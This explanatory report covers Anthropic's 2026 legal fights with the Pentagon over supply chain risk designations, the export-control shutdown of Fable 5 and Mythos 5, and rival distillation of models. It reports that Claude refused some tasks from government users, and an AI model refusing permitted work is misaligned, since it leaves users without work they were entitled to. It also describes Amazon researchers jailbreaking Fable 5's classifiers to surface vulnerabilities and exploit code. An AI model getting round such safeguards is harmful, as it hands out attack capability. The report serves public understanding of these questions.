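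Two incidents gave the objection some substance. Michael declared in court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the exclusions. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to another contractor. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Still, terms like "mass surveillance" are imprecise, and a commander would not want to argue about them with a supplier during an operation.

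Anthropic argued that legality was too weak a limit for these two uses. In its view, AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing law, so a programme could be lawful simply because nobody had thought to forbid it. It objected to autonomous weapons because it had tested Claude and did not think the model reliable enough for decisions in which a mistake could kill people. Amodei wrote to Michael that the proposals were based on knowledge of how the models fail and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

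Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many to choose from. The Pentagon could therefore have ended the company's influence by buying elsewhere, which weakens the claim that Anthropic was seizing a veto over the military. The two sides still disputed how far the government could go in punishing a supplier that refused.

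### The measures of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Judge Lin's order, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

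President Trump announced the first measure on social media the next afternoon. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to do so. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced he was ordering the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

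Hegseth's ban on commercial activity was potentially the most damaging of these measures. Read literally, it covered Anthropic's cloud providers, Amazon and Google, which also sell to the Pentagon. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised it. But Hegseth did not withdraw it, and law firms warned Pentagon contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

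### Two designations under two statutes

A supply chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier's products could compromise government systems. It lets the Pentagon exclude the supplier without the usual procedures for suspending or debarring a contractor. Hegseth made two such designations on 3 March, under statutes that differ in a few important words.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
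|---|---|---|
| Origin | A law of 2010 on the Pentagon's most sensitive systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious introduction of unwanted functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious introduction of unwanted functions, extraction of data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
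| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department described the first designation narrowly to the California court, saying it applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon project. By that account, contractors could use Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

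The designation under § 4713 restricts more of a contractor's business. Its standard contract clause forbids contractors to provide or use the excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract", according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon also ordered Anthropic's products removed from its own systems within 180 days, and contractors have been asked to certify that they do not use Claude. It is unclear whether the clause covers, for example, an aircraft maker's accounting software that runs on Claude, so some contractors may drop Claude entirely.

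Challenges under § 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the President's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The United States was at war with Iran, and the judges gave more weight to the Pentagon's control over its AI supply than to what they called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

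### Judge Lin finds retaliation

Lin's final ruling of 27 August rests mainly on the First Amendment, which protects speech from government punishment. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech.

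Lin inferred the government's motive from its own statements. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The Pentagon had used Claude under the same exclusions for about two years without recording any supply chain concern.

The government replied that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would alone have led to the designation. But it had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Lin reasoned that if the government really feared this, signing would not have prevented the designation, so the refusal alone did not explain it.

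The government's technical case had also changed. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later, his second declaration mentioned only the risk from new versions. Unlike ordinary software makers, Anthropic must train a new model to update Claude, and the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

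Lin held that § 3252 concerns covert acts and that a company openly insisting on contract terms is not an "adversary" planning sabotage. The Pentagon also never gave the required explanation of why milder measures would not work, and Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote the risk assessment that the regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence. Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand, which violated its right to due process.

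Anthropic lost one claim, that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin's permanent injunction still allows the Pentagon to use lawful means to stop buying Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read § 4713 much more broadly. They held that Anthropic manipulates the design and operation of Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but held that the statute depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that Anthropic would train Claude to refuse work that the military considered necessary and the contract permitted.

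The majority had some evidence for this fear. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users, and that there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply new versions.

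They also accepted that no milder measure was reasonably available. Reviewing every system that used Claude would have been slow and uncertain, and the Secretary could choose a "clean break". Because he had reason to act quickly, he could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term. The Pentagon had not punished Anthropic during the company's years of public advocacy for AI safety.

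Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. When a statute lists specific acts and ends with a general phrase, courts often read the phrase in light of the list. Here the list is mostly hostile acts such as sabotage, so Henderson would limit "otherwise manipulate" to intentionally subversive or deceptive conduct. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced, even in good faith, lawful restrictions the government disliked.

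The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay. Under this reading, the company could "deny" the government access and would therefore be a potential supply chain risk. The majority's definition also seems to cover every leading American AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Little beyond the Secretary's judgement separates the developers he designates from the rest.

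### How both rulings can stand

The rulings are compatible as readings of different statutes. Lin decided that Anthropic was not a hostile saboteur, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. He held only that § 4713 does not require hostility. Each court reviewed a different designation, so Lin's injunction left the § 4713 designation in force.

The two rulings are much harder to reconcile on free speech. Hegseth made both designations on the same day in the same dispute, yet Lin found that speech was a substantial motive and the D.C. Circuit found no causal connection. The courts also drew opposite conclusions from the same negotiations. The D.C. Circuit took the Pentagon's willingness to keep dealing with Anthropic after the company's public criticism as a sign that the criticism had not prompted the designation. Lin thought the government was making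 a public example of Anthropic while privately seeking a deal, which she took as further evidence of retaliation.

Part of the difficulty is that Anthropic both refused to do something and publicly explained why. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing complicity is not automatically speech, so punishing the refusal alone would not violate the First Amendment. It finds better evidence of retaliation in Trump's and Hegseth's attacks on the views the company expressed. Lin's case dealt directly with those attacks because Anthropic was challenging the orders that contained them. This may help explain the different results, but the conflict over motive remains.

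Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

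### What the designation cost

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about the designation, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But Lin blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity within a month. The surviving designation applies only to Pentagon work, and investors seem to have found that bearable. Anthropic went public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

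The next day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two exclusions in the court record. He may have been thinking of the stricter standard terms for commercial customers.

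Other officials have been friendlier. In June a separate Commerce Department order took two of Anthropic's models offline, but in September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company and the government were "in tune together". A day later Michael posted a reminder that the designation still applied. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* cites reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model. The military also used Claude in the Iran war after the contract talks collapsed.

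### The terms for other developers

Hegseth's January order applied to every AI supplier, so a developer signing a new Pentagon contract afterwards would ordinarily have had to accept "any lawful use". OpenAI announced its own deal on 27 February, the day the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic. Three days earlier, Hegseth had told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised such concerns.

OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a technical "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later published. He was writing about a rival that had just taken his company's place, so his remark is poor evidence of how well the protection works. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in support of Anthropic in a personal capacity.

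The Pentagon has been able to replace Claude, though not immediately. Michael said in June that the move to other suppliers was about two-thirds complete, and that OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini were going onto classified networks with little disruption, according to the government technology trade publication MeriTalk. Accepting the Pentagon's clause does not fully protect OpenAI and Google under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, because a safety layer that stops a model from doing a task fits the majority's idea of manipulation more closely than a written promise does.

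## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were in court over what the company's models may do, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone within hours. The American government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and no court has decided whether they were lawful.

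### Three days on the market

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They are the same model with two sets of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic made them strict enough to block many harmless requests so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of this kind and had let only a handful of organisations use one, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

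Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and rents it computing power, but also competes with it. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. This set off what *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls a 24-hour scramble.

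Accounts of that scramble differ. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), a person familiar with Anthropic said that officials gave the company 90 minutes to pull the model and had not previously mentioned a national security threat.

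Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to notify a single company privately. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main requirement, that Anthropic apply for a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Freifeld, who saw a copy for Reuters, reported that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Lutnick did not describe the evidence.

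### Why a nationality rule became a worldwide shutdown

Under the EAR, a "foreign person" is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. Anthropic could have blocked connections from abroad, but millions of foreign persons inside the country would still have had access, because an internet address shows a user's rough location, not their citizenship. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

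Business customers were no easier to sort. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, counts as American, but its developers include Canadians working from Canada. To keep serving such a company, Anthropic would have needed it to check its staff and stop some of them from using the model.

HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Another order like this one might therefore cause a narrower shutdown, but only if many users first prove their citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises other companies to consider whether they too need controls based on users' nationality.

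### The effect on Anthropic's own staff

The order also covered foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic in the United States. An engineer on a work visa could no longer use the model, even to repair the safeguards that worried the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that a lasting rule like this would make it very hard for American laboratories to attract the foreign researchers they depend on.

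The number of people such a rule affects is uncertain. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading laboratories at up to 70 per cent and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of the engineers out of their own models. That does not follow, because the rule does not apply to the many foreign-born engineers who have become citizens or permanent residents. The share locked out must be lower than the foreign-born share, though a team can stall if it loses a few specialists overnight.

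Earlier controls on emerging technologies mostly spared such employees. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy in the Biden administration, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the administration had generally exempted these controls from the deemed export rule because officials worried about the effect on American business.

Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees two weeks later, but only for Mythos 5. Under the wording of his second letter, for four days a Canadian researcher at Anthropic could work on Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards.

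### Was the bypass dangerous?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety. An official gave a somewhat different reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

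Anthropic replied that the researchers had obtained nothing that required Fable 5. In its tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, even its own small Haiku 4.5. If this is right, Chinese military intelligence would not have needed an American model to get any capability described in the Amazon report.

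The company also distinguishes between narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the American and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic thinks no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, and it argued that no frontier developer could release anything if the government recalled models over them.

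Anthropic had a great deal to gain from these tests, but they are specific enough for others to repeat. Their main limitation is that they cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a more persistent attacker might have obtained more. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards keep Fable 5's users from using the same abilities. An official who heard that Amazon had bypassed them within days of the launch could not know how much the technique would unlock.

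That uncertainty was a good reason to ask for time, but export law was a poor way to get it. Export law can restrict only foreigners, so on paper a Canadian programmer lost access to Fable 5 but an American criminal did not. McGuire complained that Canadians had lost the models while loopholes let the chips used to make such models reach China. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

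Some observers suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that Commerce did not explain why it had singled out the company, which the Pentagon was already trying to exclude as a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, so hostility to Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation.

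### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, and talks went on almost daily. The company trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. But the new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging work more often than before. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

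On 26 June Lutnick sent the second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes at length. He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

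Sources disagree about when Fable 5 returned and how long it was offline, mainly because the government and Anthropic acted on different days. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Rasser counts 18 days and dates the return to 30 June, when the controls ended, but users regained access a day later. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds the period down to two weeks, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* rounds it up to about three.

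In return, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff to help test them. It will also tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, show them its reports on malicious users before publication, and set aside computing power for government testing and research. These promises extend nearly two years of work with government testers, but Anthropic made them while it needed the government's permission to sell its best product.

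Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts. On the first day, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that standard. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party two days before the letter.

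### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions as the legal basis for the first letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

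The EAR provision is a poor match for a worldwide order, because it concerns a defined set of countries and Lutnick applied it to every foreigner everywhere. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities make the risk from foreign intelligence services plausible, but knows of no precedent for a licence requirement that ignores both the user's country and the intended use. The government could answer that a narrower rule would not stop a Russian agency from signing up under a false name from a harmless country. But the agency could also pretend to be American, and the same reasoning could turn any control on a few countries into a control on the whole world.

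The provision in the Act covers technology, which the Act defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A chip design is technology because people need it to make the chip. Lutnick did not name any item that people need Fable 5 to develop, produce or use, so it is unclear what the controlled technology is. The definition in the EAR mentions "models", but Mayer Brown traces that word back to at least 1996, when it cannot have meant language models. The AI Diffusion Rule had controlled model weights, not models as such.

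### Is using a model an export?

Even if a model counts as technology, BIS can require a licence only if Anthropic is exporting it. Rozenshtein considers three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model.

The weights fit the law best, because they are the working technology itself, and sending them abroad or showing them to a foreign engineer would probably count as an export. But the weights of Fable 5 never leave the servers it runs on, so a control on weights would affect some of Anthropic's employees and hardly any of its customers.

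Lutnick's order covered access to the models. For users abroad, the government would have to show that Anthropic sends the models out of the country, but only prompts and answers cross the border. BIS had treated such remote use as a service outside the EAR in its 2009 letter on cloud computing, and again in 2011 and 2014. All three opinions were still on its website in June.

Those opinions do not settle the matter, because a chatbot differs from a rented computer. In the business that BIS described in 2009, customers brought their own problems and took away their own results. A customer who asks Fable 5 how to find a flaw in a program may receive knowledge that came only from the provider's model. A court could decide that the reasoning in those opinions does not extend to such answers.

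Critics of the order also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 but which has not become law. The bill is weak evidence that BIS lacked the power, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

#### What counts as a release

To cover foreigners inside the United States, the government would need the deemed export rule, which applies when someone releases technology or source code to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that when BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not one either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A user of Fable 5 never sees the weights, architecture or source code, so on the ordinary reading Anthropic releases nothing to its customers.

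Harvard Law Review adds a comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code, which computers run but people can barely follow. The deemed export rule covers source code and expressly excludes object code. A skilled engineer can, with great effort, partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, but BIS does not treat that possibility as a release. A Fable 5 customer has even less to work with than someone who holds object code, because the customer has no copy of the program.

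The comparison mostly helps foreigners inside the United States. Sending object code abroad is still exporting software, so the exclusion doesn't help a customer in Toronto, who has to rely on the fact that Anthropic sends no program of any kind.

#### The argument from distillation

Commerce could try to close the gap by pointing to distillation. If a rival can train a model with similar abilities on Fable 5's answers to a huge number of questions, access may in time give away much of what the weights contain. Anthropic would find this awkward to deny, because it has publicly accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of extracting its models' capabilities this way.

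The argument would not be enough for Commerce. A distilled model imitates some of the original's behaviour but does not reproduce its weights, much as reconstructed source code only approximates what the programmer wrote. Distillation also takes far more queries than a lawyer in Toronto or a doctor in Lyon will ever send, so it might justify action against particular bulk users, but hardly a ban on every foreigner. The risk Lutnick named in the letter was use by military intelligence, which has little to do with copying.

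#### Treating the answers as technology

Another theory, suggested by Rozenshtein, is that a model's answers might themselves be technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use something the EAR controls, such as certain tools for cyberattacks. This theory avoids the problem of release because Anthropic plainly releases its models' answers to users.

This is the government's most promising route, but it would justify only a narrower order. Most of what people ask Fable 5 is unrelated to controlled items, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole without listing any. To defend a complete ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed. Answers that the model has not yet written also look like the "potential access" that BIS excluded in 2016.

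### Other possible legal grounds

The EAR does not apply to published software, and Harvard Law Review considers this exception a plausible argument for Anthropic. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, so it was very public in the everyday sense. But the argument is in tension with the point that Anthropic releases nothing. It is hard to maintain that Anthropic has published a model to customers who never receive it. The exception fits open-weight models much better.

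BIS could instead have put the models on its control list, which would at least have made the rule clear to other developers. According to the Harvard Law Review, this was unlikely because the administration had rescinded the Diffusion Rule. The rule's entry for model weights was in fact still in the regulations, though unenforced, but it would not have made access to a model count as an export. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, once BIS has worked out which technical features make a model worrying.

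The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions, is broader in one respect because it covers transactions as well as exports. The Treasury already uses it to deny Russia certain cloud-based services. But Congress has excluded "informational materials" from the act, and these might well include a chatbot's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Executive Order 13873, a related order on information technology, was meant to address risky imports from foreign adversaries, so using it to ban exports to Canada would reverse its purpose.

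BIS's November rule on renting advanced chips regulates the shipment or transfer of hardware. A hosted model involves neither, so the rule does not strengthen the theory behind the June letter.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to set the order aside. It had lost the model at the centre of its software development and told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, also feared that the government could treat another developer, such as OpenAI, the same way, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

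Legion argued that no statute supported the order. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The doctrine had been central in February, when the Supreme Court struck down tariffs the administration had imposed under emergency powers. It may well apply to an order that shuts down a product for hundreds of millions of users, although the government could reply that Congress gave it export powers for this kind of security decision.

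*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped its claims once the models were back online, so the court never ruled on them. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may get a company back to business faster than litigation. It did here, but the next developer to receive such a letter will have no ruling from this case to cite.

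In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review licence applications, but BIS does not necessarily consult them in the same way before it sends an is-informed letter. BIS therefore needed less consultation to impose the worldwide ban than to review an application for a licence under it.

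Kessler would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. He attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of Commerce that tests frontier models. If CAISI evaluated the bypass before the letter went out, it had about a day to do so. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

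### Who gets new models first

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which was supposed to make such confrontations unnecessary. It gave agencies until 1 August to set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and the two sides would choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement.

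The letter to Anthropic made the executive order's voluntary path less voluntary. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow that path. Anthropic had worked with government testers before the launch and still received the letter.

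Officials then asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it gave the model to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had shared the participants' names with the government and called the arrangement a short-term step towards a wider release in the coming weeks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the partners as government-approved, which suggests more government control than OpenAI's wording does. OpenAI described a request, whereas Graylin and Rosenwasser write as if the administration had extended the Anthropic restrictions to GPT-5.6. After seeing what had happened to its main competitor, OpenAI had little reason to risk refusing.

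Officials therefore had a say in who could use both companies' newest models that week. For Mythos 5 this power was explicit, because any organisation not on Lutnick's list needed a licence. The Commerce Department had published no criteria for the list. Even after the department lifted the controls, Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government over access for other Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad. A place on such a list can be valuable to a company that defends computer networks, and a company left off had no obvious way to appeal.

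Rasser proposes a statutory agency to replace these improvised decisions. It would review models for 30 days before release. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to check a specific claim and could impose a temporary remedy in proportion to the danger, but it would have to publish written findings within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak might lead only to a repair and closer monitoring. The agency may be hard to staff, since Rasser would build it around CAISI, which has about 30 employees and has received some $30 million since 2024. McGuire, who favours strong export controls, also wants a predictable framework, but he concedes that creating one is hard, since the Biden administration spent a year on the Diffusion Rule alone.

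Anthropic has continued to release its strongest models in two versions. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 was limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that by late 2026 the company was selling that model to individuals and businesses, both directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

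## The dispute over training on a rival's outputs

On 22 July 2026, three weeks after Anthropic put Fable 5 back online, the White House accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of distilling it to build Kimi K3. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In June, Osmonbekov (2026) had pointed out in Fortune that American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation, even on a large scale. American developers have therefore relied on their terms of service and on technical defences, while officials in Washington have argued about penalties.

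### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To distil a model, a developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts, records the answers and trains the student to predict them. If x is a prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

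−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability the student assigns to a token, given the prompt and all earlier tokens. The sum shrinks as the student assigns higher probabilities to the teacher's tokens.

A developer that distils its own model can train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, or on the teacher's internal activations. A customer of a hosted model usually gets only the text. Each example then teaches the student less, but the text still shows how the teacher approaches a problem, and a customer can collect millions of examples. The student ends up behaving similarly to the teacher even though its weights are different, so a customer can copy capabilities without access to the teacher's weights.

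The most valuable output for training another model is the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. The model being trained learns far more from the steps of a hard mathematics problem than from the correct answer alone, because the steps show the method. For this reason, OpenAI and Anthropic now hide or summarise much of their models' reasoning.

Distillation can work with surprisingly few examples. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned small models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated with its own reasoning model, R1. The small models were already competent, and they became much better at mathematics. How much a model gains from distillation depends partly on the number of outputs and the computing power available to train it, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body founded by leading American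 developers. Moonshot would still have needed an enormous pretraining run to build Kimi K3, regardless of what it took from Claude. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, treats distillation as one of China's responses to its shortage of computing power.

Every large laboratory uses distillation, mainly because small models are cheaper to run. Google and Meta have both trained smaller models on the outputs of larger ones. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised if it happens within one company or if the model supplying the outputs is open and has a permissive licence. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers of any nationality from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

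### The developers' own bans

Both companies also refuse Chinese customers, although no American law required this when they introduced their bans. OpenAI never officially offered its models in mainland China, but many Chinese programmers used them anyway. In June 2024 it told these programmers it would start blocking their traffic on 9 July. Alibaba, Baidu and Z.ai offered them free credits to switch to Chinese models. Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, continued to serve eligible Chinese customers.

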